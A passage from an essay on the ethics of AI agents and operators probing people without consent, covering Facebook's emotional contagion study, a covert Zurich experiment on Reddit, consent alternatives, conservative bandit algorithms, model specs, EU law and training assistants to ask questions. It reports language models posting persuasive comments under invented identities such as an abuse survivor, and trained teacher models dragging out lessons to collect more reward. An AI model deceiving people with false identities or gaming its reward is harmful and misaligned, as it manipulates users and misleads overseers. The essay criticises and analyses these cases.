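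*Subjects' and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments* reports a survey that asked more directly about consent. Respondents consistently considered experiments without consent less acceptable, and for some designs up to half said they would rather not be included unless they had agreed. Asking for consent wouldn't satisfy everyone, since Vogt and colleagues report separate work in which many people objected even to experiments with consent. A dislike of experiments doesn't prove that a particular test wrongs anyone, but these results make it hard for an operator to assume that nearly everyone would have agreed.

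### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page that shows posts from friends. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, wanted to know whether emotions spread between people who don't meet in person. The software left out a share of friends' posts with positive words for some users and with negative words for others. For comparison groups, it left out a similar share of posts at random. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages.

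In one covert probe of a population, people who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and more negative ones in their own posts. Those who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The changes were tiny, at most about one word in a thousand.

The results appeared in June 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the paper, the study was consistent with Facebook's data use policy, and users had given informed consent by accepting that policy when they opened their accounts. Kashmir Hill then reported in Forbes that Facebook had added research to the policy's list of uses only in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Even if the policy had listed research earlier, users would not have learned from that word that Facebook might try to alter their mood.

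Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its review board didn't need to examine the project because Facebook had run the experiment and the academics had seen only the results. In July 2014 the journal published an expression of concern. The journal's editor-in-chief accepted that the Common Rule didn't bind Facebook as a private company, but was concerned that the data collection might not have fully followed the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out.

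Kramer defended the study's purpose in a public post. The team had worried that friends' happy posts might make people feel left out, or that friends' unhappy posts might drive people away from Facebook. He apologised for how the paper described the research and for any anxiety it caused, and wrote that the benefits of the research might not have justified the anxiety. In October 2014 Facebook announced stricter internal review for research on sensitive subjects.

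*Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* (2021) says that the participants in Facebook's experiment were manipulated and harmed. The manipulation is easier to establish than the harm. An average change of one word in a thousand is trivial, but it doesn't show whether a few people reacted badly. Facebook could select anyone who used the site in English, including people who were already depressed.

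Meyer's argument about untested policies has some force here, because Facebook's ranking software was already deciding which posts people saw. But Facebook was testing whether it could make people sadder, and it would have had trouble defending a policy of hiding friends' good news from everyone.

The researchers probably didn't need to keep the whole study secret. Facebook had 1.23 billion users by the end of 2013 (*The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research*, 2014). If one in a thousand had agreed to take part in experiments without knowing the details, Facebook would have had more than a million volunteers. Randomly assigning those volunteers to different conditions would have shown whether the effect existed.

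### AI comments on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to argue with people on Reddit's r/changemyview without telling them. People on this forum post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view. The forum bans undisclosed AI-generated comments.

The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments through accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. Some comments claimed false identities, such as a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, a second model read each target's posting history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the first could tailor its argument. The researchers falsely told a model that the users had given informed consent.

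The researchers reported in their draft results that AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. Tailored comments earned them 18% of the time and untailored ones 17%, so profiling people seems to have added almost nothing.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the test in March 2025, after they had collected the data. They defended the secrecy by saying that people who knew about the test would not have reacted naturally. They said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful, and that malicious groups could already use the same methods. They acknowledged breaking the forum's rules but believed the subject was important enough to justify it.

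The moderators complained to the university and made the experiment public on 26 April. They wrote that people came to the forum to discuss views with other people and had not volunteered as subjects. They also reported that the researchers had switched from the arguments described in their ethics application to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again.

The university said its ethics commission had reviewed the project beforehand and warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. The commission's non-binding advice was to justify the approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal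 officer announced legal demands against the university and the researchers. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said its ethics commission would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before they began.

Users of r/changemyview had not consented to this covert probe. They ask strangers to try to change their minds, which might make the case for consent seem stronger here than for the other covert probes described so far, but they had agreed to arguments under the forum's rules, which excluded undisclosed AI. The false identities made matters worse, because readers have good reason to give extra weight to a survivor's account of abuse. A model that invents such an account persuades people with false evidence, so its comment is manipulation as well as a probe.

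The secrecy was also probably unnecessary. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had already used posts from the same forum to test persuasion without posting anything there. It had models write replies and asked human testers to judge them. This is less realistic than a live discussion, but the researchers could also have recruited volunteers and told them they might sometimes be talking to an AI.

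### What could stand in for consent

An operator faces two obstacles to asking for consent. Asking some people would change the behaviour the operator wants to measure, and others, such as the driver in the next lane, can't be asked in time.

General advance consent deals with the first obstacle. A service asks people once whether it may test certain things on them, but doesn't say when. This distorts the results less, since users who know only that a test will happen some time this year have little reason to behave differently today. But people who give broad permission may not know what they are permitting. Someone who agrees to "experiments on our service" may be thinking of page layouts, not of their friends' posts disappearing. The service could ask separately about layouts, prices, safety features and anything meant to affect mood. People who agree may still differ from those who don't,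 and advance consent doesn't cover bystanders.

An opt-out includes everyone unless they object, so the sample is more representative. But an opt-out is useful only to people who know about it, and *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* (2022) notes that people in A/B tests on social media are rarely aware of the tests. If 2% of people opt out, the other 98% haven't necessarily accepted the test. For drivers, an opt-out could mean collecting more personal data than the nudge itself requires, because a car would have to identify every vehicle around it to check which drivers had objected.

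Telling people afterwards that they were probed at least lets them complain, and sometimes withdraw their data, as participants in Zhan and colleagues' chatbot study could. It can't give back their time or undo a collision, and it may be too late to undo a change of opinion. The operator also can't always reach them, since a car usually has no way to contact a driver it has already passed. Disclosure can upset people who would never have noticed the probing, but that is a poor reason for secrecy if they are upset about what the operator did.

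A community can sometimes decide together whether to allow a test. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* (2025) argues for involving the people affected by experiments on social media. The Zurich researchers could have asked the moderators before starting, and the moderators could have kept the dates secret. The University of Minnesota researchers could have asked a senior Linux maintainer for permission without warning the people who would review the patches. But moderators aren't elected, and a majority can approve a test whose burden falls on a minority. Drivers who share a road have no moderators, and a city council's approval would be a very indirect form of agreement.

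Where no community exists, an operator could describe the probe to a sample of similar people and ask whether they would mind. If half object, as happened with some designs in the survey of political experiments, the operator has a strong reason to stop. But even if only 3% object, a probe of a million people would include about 30,000 who would have refused, and the operator can't tell who they are.

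Independent review can take bystanders into account and catch risks that people wouldn't notice on their own. The Zurich commission identified the main problems beforehand, but its advice wasn't binding, and according to the moderators it never saw the final design. Cornell's review board didn't examine the Facebook study. A board with real authority and accurate plans can judge whether a risk is low and whether secrecy is necessary, but it can't consent to the risk on someone's behalf.

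The driver in the next lane remains the hardest case. Reviewers could require that a nudge be no more dangerous than the ones human drivers ordinarily make, and the company could publish what its cars do. A sign on the car would give other drivers some warning, but it would also make it easier for them to exploit the car's caution.

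## Setting limits on probing

When an agent can't ask someone for consent, as with the driver in the next lane, its designers can still limit what it does to them. They can assign each probe a penalty that the agent subtracts from its expected gain, as Sadigh and colleagues' planner does for danger. Or they can set a constraint that no gain can override, such as a rule that the car must never come within a metre of another car.

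### How a price can fail

Suppose a company's software decides how many people to include in a test. The first few people teach it the most, so let the value of the result grow with the square root of n, the number tested. If S measures the stakes and p is the price for burdening one person, the software maximises

S × √n − p × n

and its best choice is n = (S / 2p)². The table shows what happens with a price of 1 point per person:

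| Stakes (S) | Real burden per person | People tested | Real net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2,500 | +2,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 250,000 | +250,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 2,500 | −5,000 |

In the second row, the stakes are ten times as high and the software tests a hundred times as many people. The total still looks good, but the company may get the gain while everyone else bears the burden. If the test carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of serious injury, the expected number of injuries rises from 0.025 to 2.5. A cap would limit the test to 2,500 people whatever the stakes. Raising the price to 10 would also keep the test at 2,500 people here, but the designers would have to predict the stakes and adjust the price whenever the stakes changed.

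In the third row, the designers underestimate the burden. The software calculates that it will produce a net gain of 2,500 points, but it causes a net loss of 5,000. With a correct estimate of the burden, it would have tested only 156 people, for a net gain of 625 points.

Underestimating losses does even more damage when an agent chooses among many probes, because it picks the ones with the lowest estimated losses. Suppose each of 100 probes would gain 3 points and lose 5, and the designers' estimates of the loss are right on average. If ten of those estimates are as low as 2 and the rest are above 3, the agent will use exactly those ten probes and lose a net 2 points each time.

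Constraints also depend on accurate measurement. A car that misjudges distances will break the one-metre rule without detecting it. A constraint can also block a probe that everyone would want. For example, an assistant limited to three questions can't ask a fourth about a nut allergy.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, lists three situations in which firm rules work better than judgement: when errors may be so severe that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgement may be unreliable, and when the lack of a firm commitment may reward people for manipulating the model. By those standards, an agent deciding whether to probe can count a minute of a user's time as a penalty to weigh against the probe's benefits. Danger to a stranger calls for a firm constraint, because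 the agent knows little about the stranger and its operator benefits if it underestimates the danger.

### Limits that come with a guarantee

Some bandit algorithms, which learn by trying options on successive people, have a constraint built in. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, considered a company that wants to try new strategies without letting its revenue fall too far below what its usual strategy earns. If the usual strategy earns μ₀ per round, the algorithm must satisfy

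total reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

for every t. With α at 0.05 and a baseline of 1 per round, 200 rounds allow a total loss of 10. Earlier work had required this only at one fixed time, so an algorithm could lose heavily at the start and recover later. Here it can be only 1 point behind after 20 rounds.

To stay within the limit, the algorithm assumes that a new option will get its lowest possible score. Suppose the safe option scores 1 point per round and a new option could score as low as 0. After 19 rounds of the safe option, the algorithm can try the new one, because even a score of 0 would leave it with 19 points, exactly 95% of the 20 it would have earned from the safe option alone. It can try the new option again at once if it scores 1.2, but must use the safe one for another 19 rounds if it scores 0. As results come in, the algorithm replaces the assumed 0 with the lowest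 average score that is still plausible given the data, so it can explore more freely.

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) calls the margin that builds up in safe rounds a "conservative budget". Wu and colleagues proved that their algorithm is almost the best possible when each option's odds stay fixed. The constraint seems to slow learning more when rewards can change in any way, even to the algorithm's disadvantage.

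The guarantee can cover either expected rewards or actual ones. Suppose an option scores 1 for 95 people in 100 and 0 for the other five. Its expected reward is 0.95, so a limit on expected rewards allows it from the first round. But the first person has a 5% chance of getting nothing, which would break a limit on actual rewards. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) uses the stricter version, which requires the rewards people actually received to stay above the limit at every step.

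The baseline can also differ from person to person. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), it is whatever the company's existing strategy would have done in that round. The basic version assumes the company already knows how well that strategy works, which is reasonable for one it has used for years. As with other bandits, the protection covers only what the company counts as a reward.

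These calculations also assume that each round starts afresh. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers agents whose actions have lasting effects, so going back to the safe strategy may not repair the loss. A shop that has driven customers away with a price test can restore the old prices, but the customers may not come back. Such an agent has to be more cautious about departing from the baseline.

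### When one person bears the whole loss

A guarantee on the total can be very unfair. If each of the 200 rounds involves a different person, the algorithm can give ten people nothing and the other 190 the full baseline. The total is 190, which meets the guarantee, but those ten people bear the whole loss.

A per-person guarantee would require that

reward for person i ≥ (1 − α) × baseline for person i

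for every person i. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a constraint of this kind, under which every single round must reach at least 1 − α of its baseline. If each round is one person, nobody can expect to lose more than 5%.

Someone who uses the service 20 times could still lose 5% of the reward on each visit, which adds up to the reward from one full visit, so the operator also has to limit how often it tests the same person. The constraint applies to expected rewards, so an unlucky person could still get nothing. If a probe might injure someone, the operator needs a separate limit on the worst outcome.

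A per-person limit can also increase the total burden, because gentler changes take more people to detect. By the sample-size formula for A/B tests, a change one-twentieth the size takes 400 times as many people. If a probe that takes 1 point from each of ten people is limited to 0.05 points per person, it needs 4,000 people, and the total loss rises from 10 points to 200. This is worth it if the alternative is that ten people lose access to something they rely on, but not if the burden is a few seconds of waiting, since nobody minds losing ten seconds much more than losing half a second. Some probes also stop working when they get gentler. For example, a driver won't react to a nudge too small to notice.

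### Learning without deliberate exploration

An agent may not need to explore at all. A greedy algorithm gives each person whatever currently looks best for them, and anything it learns is a by-product, so it isn't probing. Kannan and colleagues (2018) studied such algorithms in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem*, partly for ethical reasons. When an algorithm decides who gets a loan or a drug, exploring means treating one person worse for the benefit of people who come later.

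The danger is that a greedy algorithm will drop a good option after some bad luck and never try it again, as could happen with the two checkout pages. Variety among users can prevent this. Suppose a language-learning app can send people a daily reminder, and the number of lessons this adds per week is

effect = w × x

where x is 1 for people who study in the evening and −1 for people who study in the morning. The true value of w is 1, so reminders help evening learners and annoy morning learners. After a few misleading results, the app estimates w at −0.5 and sends reminders only to morning learners. They do fewer lessons, the estimate rises above zero, and the app starts reminding evening learners instead. If everyone studied in the evening, the app would send no reminders and would never discover its mistake.

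Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2021), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that a greedy algorithm choosing between two options can learn about as fast as possible if the people it serves differ enough. Kannan and colleagues showed that a little random variation is enough, even if an adversary otherwise chooses who turns up. In some settings the algorithm also needs a little data on each option before it starts. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) strengthens these results by showing that, when the data are diverse enough, the greedy algorithm almost matches the best learning rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem. It also notes that greedy algorithms do badly on many other kinds of problems.

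All these proofs assume that rewards depend linearly on people's characteristics, as in the reminder example. An operator can't always tell in advance whether its users meet the conditions. Bastani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm called Greedy-First, which starts out greedy and begins to explore only if the data suggest it isn't learning enough. Operators could adopt the same rule for probing in general, and experiment on people only after they have failed to learn enough without experiments.

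Greedy algorithms still make mistakes that leave people worse off. The app sent the morning learners reminders that made them study less, though it was choosing the option it estimated was better for them. The method is also of little use for the car in the next lane, because watching thousands of varied drivers would improve a general model of driving but not show whether this particular driver is paying attention.

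### Written rules for language models

A chatbot's designers can't list every question it might ask, so they write rules in ordinary language and train the model to follow them. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations that their instructions don't cover. The spec gives each principle a level of authority. Nobody in a conversation can override a "root" principle, but a user can explicitly override a "user" one.

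This document and Anthropic's constitution both have rules relevant to probing, though neither has a chapter on it. Three probes show how much those rules cover.

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to ask when a request is unclear. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask when there is genuine ambiguity. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants a model to check when it expects that someone might not stand by their request after thinking it over.

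One of the spec's examples resembles the earlier case of Alice and the pizza. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. The model would break the rules by ordering the cake immediately or by flatly refusing. It should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait. This question is an open probe and, unlike an unprompted offer of pizza, doesn't tempt the user.

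To cut down on repeated questions, the spec should also have models carry over preferences from earlier conversations, but keep what the user said separate from what the model inferred. Otherwise, the model could treat its guess that someone likes aisle seats as a known preference and never check it. Neither company specifies how much doubt justifies a question, so the model has to decide for itself whether the benefit of asking is worth the interruption.

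Suppose a shop's AI assistant chats with customers about their holiday plans to estimate how much they would pay for a coat. Under a test in Claude's constitution, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. Here the assistant would have to disclose that it asked about the holiday to work out how much to charge, and few shops would want it to tell customers that.

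The test allows some covert probes. An assistant might ask how someone slept to judge whether they are too tired to sign a contract, and could comfortably explain why afterwards. The test's weakness is that the model applies it to itself. A model trained to treat pricing questions as normal business might be comfortable disclosing something that customers would hate.

OpenAI's rules are less specific about questions. The red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, include a ban on using its models for manipulation and a commitment to protect people's privacy when they interact with AI. Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found the red lines unchanged. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, reports a new privacy example in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The model must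 not mention the pregnancy that the user confided in another conversation. This example doesn't settle whether a model may draw out a secret, because it is only about passing one on. The new spec also forbids evading a prohibition through delegation, so a model that may not ask something itself may not get another agent to ask it.

Suppose a user wants a second-hand bicycle priced at €400, and the user's agent offers the seller €200 to see how she reacts. Askell and colleagues distinguish "principals", whose instructions Claude follows, from third parties such as the seller, whose interests it should still take into account. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. A low offer meets this standard if the user would honour it, since sellers expect haggling. It would be dishonest to invent a buyer and make an offer in their name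 only to find out how low the seller would go.

The Model Spec deals with bystanders mainly through its principle on side effects. According to 日本時事新聞, a model needs "explicit and specific permission" for side effects that harm other people more than social norms allow. Those norms allow ordinary haggling but not a string of fake offers. In October, however, OpenAI moved this principle from the root level to the user level, so the user who gains from a probe can also authorise it. The seller would then have to rely on other rules on harm and honesty, which still apply.

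Another new rule, set at the root level, gives bystanders firmer protection. A model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. An agent therefore can't justify sending fake offers by arguing that the seller probably doesn't exist.

Both companies rely mostly on the model's judgement. Anthropic sets a few hard constraints, none of which concerns ordinary probing, and wants Claude to weigh all other considerations together. The harm a probe does therefore counts against it but can be outweighed, an approach with the weaknesses described above. Askell and colleagues' reasons for preferring firm rules seem to apply to probes that affect bystanders, because the user gains from the probe and the model has little information about how much it harms the seller. A rule such as "Never make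 an offer that the user wouldn't honour" would be easy to state and check.

Written rules also lack a guarantee like the one Wu and colleagues proved. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow the spec. Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude.

### What the law requires

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that rely on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It covers systems that have these effects unintentionally as well as those designed to have them.

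The harm condition excludes most of the probes described so far. A shopper who reveals her holiday plans and pays €5 more for a coat has probably not suffered significant harm, however deceptive the question was. A chatbot that got someone to reveal their debts and then talked them into a ruinous loan would much more clearly have caused significant harm.

The Act also has rules on testing AI in real-world conditions, which do require consent. They apply to "high-risk" systems on a list that includes tools for hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. A developer that wants to test such a system on people before releasing it must get a national authority to approve its plan, and must normally finish the test within six months. It must explain the test to participants and get their consent. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted,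 and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them. The police can skip consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm participants.

These rules are close to what the Belmont Report recommends, but they leave out most commercial probing. Shop prices and entertainment feeds are generally not on the high-risk list. The rules cover testing before release, so they don't clearly apply to a company that runs A/B tests on a hiring tool it already sells. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle-safety law.

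Under the 2024 text, the testing rules apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems and allowing more real-world testing, including of cars. Anyone planning a test should check the current consolidated text.

In 2019, US Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the DETOUR Act (Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction), which would have covered the experiments that the EU rules miss. It would have barred online services with more than 100 million users from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each user's informed consent. Each service would also have needed an independent review board with the power to reject experiments, and would have had to tell users at least every 90 days about experiments meant to promote engagement or purchases. Senators introduced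 new versions in 2021 and 2023, but none of the three became law.

Facebook's emotional contagion study would have needed consent under this bill, and TikTok's holdout probably would have too. The bill would not have covered the Zurich researchers, because they didn't run Reddit. Meyer's objection about untested policies also applies to the bill. A company would have needed every user's consent to try a new feed on 1% of them, but not to impose it on everyone at once, so the bill might have encouraged companies to skip the test. Exempting low-risk tests that a review board has approved, as the Common Rule does for research, would reduce that incentive.

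### Testing in public

Consent rules do little to protect pedestrians and other drivers, who can't realistically give consent. In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) borrow three protections from medical research, two of which don't require consent. The principles apply to any technology that poses significant risks to its users' physical or mental wellbeing, whether or not its maker classifies it as a safety system. Their examples are automated driving and social media algorithms.

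Informed consent would require testers to tell people that they are part of an experiment, explain its purpose and risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out. Millar and Heppner note that typical licence agreements don't meet this standard. They don't explain how a pedestrian could opt out of a test on a public road.

Their principle of standard of care is more useful there. Medical researchers normally can't withhold an established treatment from patients in order to test a new one, even if that delays the research. For AI, the principle would require keeping existing safeguards in place during a test. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior" while it tested its software. The chief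 research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety thought the Volvo system might have prevented her death. The safety driver, who was distracted, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

The same principle applies to cars that probe, although Uber wasn't probing Herzberg. A planner that edges a car towards other drivers should never be able to switch off automatic braking to get a clearer reaction. This is a constraint in the sense used above. Its natural baseline is how safe people would be without the test, and they should be at least that safe during it.

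The principle is harder to apply when nobody has shown that a new safeguard works. TikTok could argue that its revised feed was unproven in 2021, so keeping 10% of users on the old one did not deny them a proven safeguard. That argument would weaken with every month that TikTok's own data showed the new feed to be safer, and a holdout of up to a year gave the company plenty of time to find out whether it was. The Algo Refresh placebo that New York alleges is easier to judge, since TikTok was already offering other users the working version.

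The last principle is adverse event reporting. Drug companies must report serious reactions to their products, and Millar and Heppner want the makers of risky AI to do the same. Regulators or industry bodies could then stop a test when the harm passed an agreed threshold, and the public could base its consent on the reports. Pooling reports would also help detect rare harms, which a single company's test can easily miss.

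But raw counts can mislead. Millar and Heppner cite 2023 press reports that linked Tesla's automated driving systems to 736 crashes and 17 deaths since 2019 and attributed almost all reported automation-related crashes to Teslas. Those figures don't show how far the cars had driven or how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Reports on probing would need to include the number of probes as well as the number of accidents. Ten near-misses in a thousand probes would be alarming, but ten in a million might be fewer than human drivers cause when they edge into a lane.

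## How training makes an agent probe more or less

An agent's training largely determines which probes it tends to choose. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score called a reward, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an assistant handles the same vague request for a picture twice. In one conversation it asks what the picture is for and receives a reward of 0.6. In the other it asks about the colour of the curtains and receives 0.2. Training makes the first question more likely because its reward is above the average of 0.4, and the second less likely because its reward is below it. The model can therefore learn whether to ask questions, and which ones to ask, without explicit instructions.

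The questions a model learns to ask depend on what it is rewarded for. If a travel assistant is rewarded for booking the right flight, asking about departure times increases its reward, but asking about the traveller's health usually doesn't. If it is rewarded for knowing more about the traveller, both questions increase its reward. If it is rewarded for the traveller's approval, it does best to avoid tiresome questions and find out what the traveller likes to hear.

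A model may need tens of thousands of conversations to learn this way, so developers usually train it with simulated users. These are typically other language models with instructions about what the "person" wants.

### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

M R and colleagues, whose breakfast picture came up earlier, trained an assistant to ask better questions about images. They started with full written descriptions of photographs. One language model split each description into separate details, and a program hid between 1 and 15 of them, choosing important ones more often. Another model rewrote the rest as a short request, which was all the assistant saw. The simulated user had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. Finally, the assistant wrote its own description, and a judge, also a language model, checked it for the hidden details:

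reward = hidden details recovered / details hidden

The assistant attempted each request 32 times, and training compared each attempt's score with the average for that request. If a detail was so easy to guess that every attempt recovered it, the average rose too, so no question got credit for recovering it. A full training run could involve 76,800 conversations.

One version of the simulated user answered every question. Another could lose patience at any point, according to the formula

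P(answers at most b questions) = (b / B)^1.5

where B is the most questions the assistant could ask. With B at 10, there was a 35% chance that the user would answer no more than five. M R and colleagues expected this to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first.

Before training, the assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, recovered 27.7% of the hidden details when it asked the patient user one question per detail. After training with that user, it recovered 78.2%. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better. Training with the impatient user brought no clear benefit. Even with impatient users, the assistant trained that way recovered 65.9%, while the one trained with the patient user recovered 69.1%.

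The assistants were worse at deciding when to stop asking. When they could choose how many questions to ask, they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one per hidden detail. This isn't surprising, because the number of questions was fixed during training.

### The test with real people

M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study, meaning they recorded their plan in advance. It covered 456 sessions with 76 people. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered up to 15 questions. Each participant did three sessions with the untrained assistant and three with the one trained on the patient user.

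| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the reference | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

Both improvements were statistically significant. A program computes the similarity scores by comparing texts and images, so they don't measure whether people liked the pictures more.

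Both assistants kept asking until the participant stopped answering, so the trained one asked fewer questions because people stopped sooner, not because it had learned restraint. M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they felt they had said enough. The trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer and drew answers about 17 words longer, which may have tired people sooner. Training limited the number of questions but not their length, so packing more into each one was a good way to raise the score. Still, people got closer matches in less time, which is good evidence that skills learned from simulated users can carry over to real ones.

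Participants could look at the photograph whenever they liked, so most questions had a definite answer. A traveller who has never thought about aisle seats has no ready answer, and the study doesn't show how well this training works when a question helps to create the preference.

### Charging for the user's effort

A reward for results alone doesn't discourage a model from burdening the user with questions. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, using assistants that had to find the faulty part of a program from a vague report. Their full reward subtracted 0.1 for a question the simulated user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one the user would have to look something up to answer. It also rewarded the assistant for following each simulated user's preferences about how to ask questions, including some users' preference for no questions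 at all.

| | Task score | Sessions with little effort for the user | Sessions that respected the user's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Reward for the task only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Full reward | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

The last column covers only sessions in which the assistant asked something. Training on the task reward alone made the assistant much better at the job but no easier to work with. Training on the full reward made it easier to work with and lowered the task score by only half a point. Sun and colleagues also counted a session as high-effort if the assistant guessed wrong without asking, since the user would have to find and correct the mistake. This kept an assistant from getting a good effort score just by not asking questions.

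*Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) describes a similar reward, with penalties for repeating a question, asking several at once and failing to stop.

### Questions for tasks that haven't come up yet

Models can also learn to question people by imitating examples, without a reward. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues at Google, 2025) starts with written profiles of people's taste in films. A language model ranked the parts of each profile from general to specific and wrote questions that would reveal them. The researchers then removed the answers one by one, the most specific first, until the profile was empty. The same steps in reverse order show which question to ask next, given what the assistant already knows.

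After training on these examples, the model asked about genre and era first, then directors, and finally details such as special effects. It asked a simulated user up to ten questions and rebuilt the profile from the answers. The overlap in wording between the rebuilt profile and the true one rose from 0.40 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The aim was to build a complete profile, and none of the training examples taught the model to stop asking questions and recommend a film. Someone who only wants something to watch tonight could be asked ten questions when two would be enough.

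In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give a better reason to ask more than the current task requires. Suppose asking about seats takes 0.15 points of effort from the user, and knowing the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. An assistant that considers one booking at a time will never ask, but over four flights the answer adds 0.20, so it should. Their assistant estimates how often an answer will be useful and subtracts the burden of asking. Wang and colleagues didn't train a model to do this, but developers could use the same calculation as a training reward.

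They tested the assistant on 180 simulated users with up to 20 tasks each. About a third of the unknown preferences worth asking about were, like the seat preference, too minor to justify a question for any single task. An assistant that considered only the current task learned 5% of these, and the new one learned 80%. But an ideal planner, which knew every answer and every future task, learned only 45%, so the new assistant asked too much. Over ten tasks, 39% of what it asked about was no use, compared with 3% for the ideal planner.

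When an assistant plans ahead, it is harder to judge whether its questions are needed. If it asks about aeroplane seats while booking a hotel, the answer won't help with the hotel. The question is justified only if the user will book enough flights. The user is 0.05 points better off with four flights and 0.05 worse off with two. When the assistant asks, neither the user nor anyone reading the conversation can check its forecast of how many flights the user will book. Almost any personal question might be useful some day, so an operator that wants the data for advertising could also claim that the question will help with later tasks.

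The forecasts may add little, since results were about the same when Wang and colleagues instead assumed that every kind of task was equally likely. A language model that picked the facts it rated most worth knowing did much worse. It asked about every irrelevant attribute, and once the burden of answering was counted, users were worse off than if it had asked nothing.

### Rewarding curiosity

Some researchers reward a model directly for learning about the user. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model taught simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After each exchange, a second model read the conversation and estimated the probability of each preference. The teacher's usual reward was for the quality of the lesson, and the curiosity reward added

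P(true preference) after the exchange − P(true preference) before it

The teacher soon learned to ask about the preference in its first message. A language model judged its lessons better tailored to the student than those of an ordinary teacher in 75% of comparisons, but better overall in only 40%. For a version that used the logarithm of the probability, the figures were 74% and 57.5%.

Small changes to such a reward can have large effects. Suppose the first question in a ten-exchange lesson raises the probability from chance (50%) to 90%, and it stays there. A reward for improvement totals 0.4 over the lesson, while a reward for how far the probability exceeds chance gives 0.4 after every exchange, or 4 in total. Teachers trained with the second reward dragged out their lessons to collect more of it.

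Wan and colleagues cite a theorem under which rewarding improvement speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. The theorem concerns conversations that never end. In a conversation that ends, the rewards add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so the agent can still be rewarded for a question that doesn't improve the lesson.

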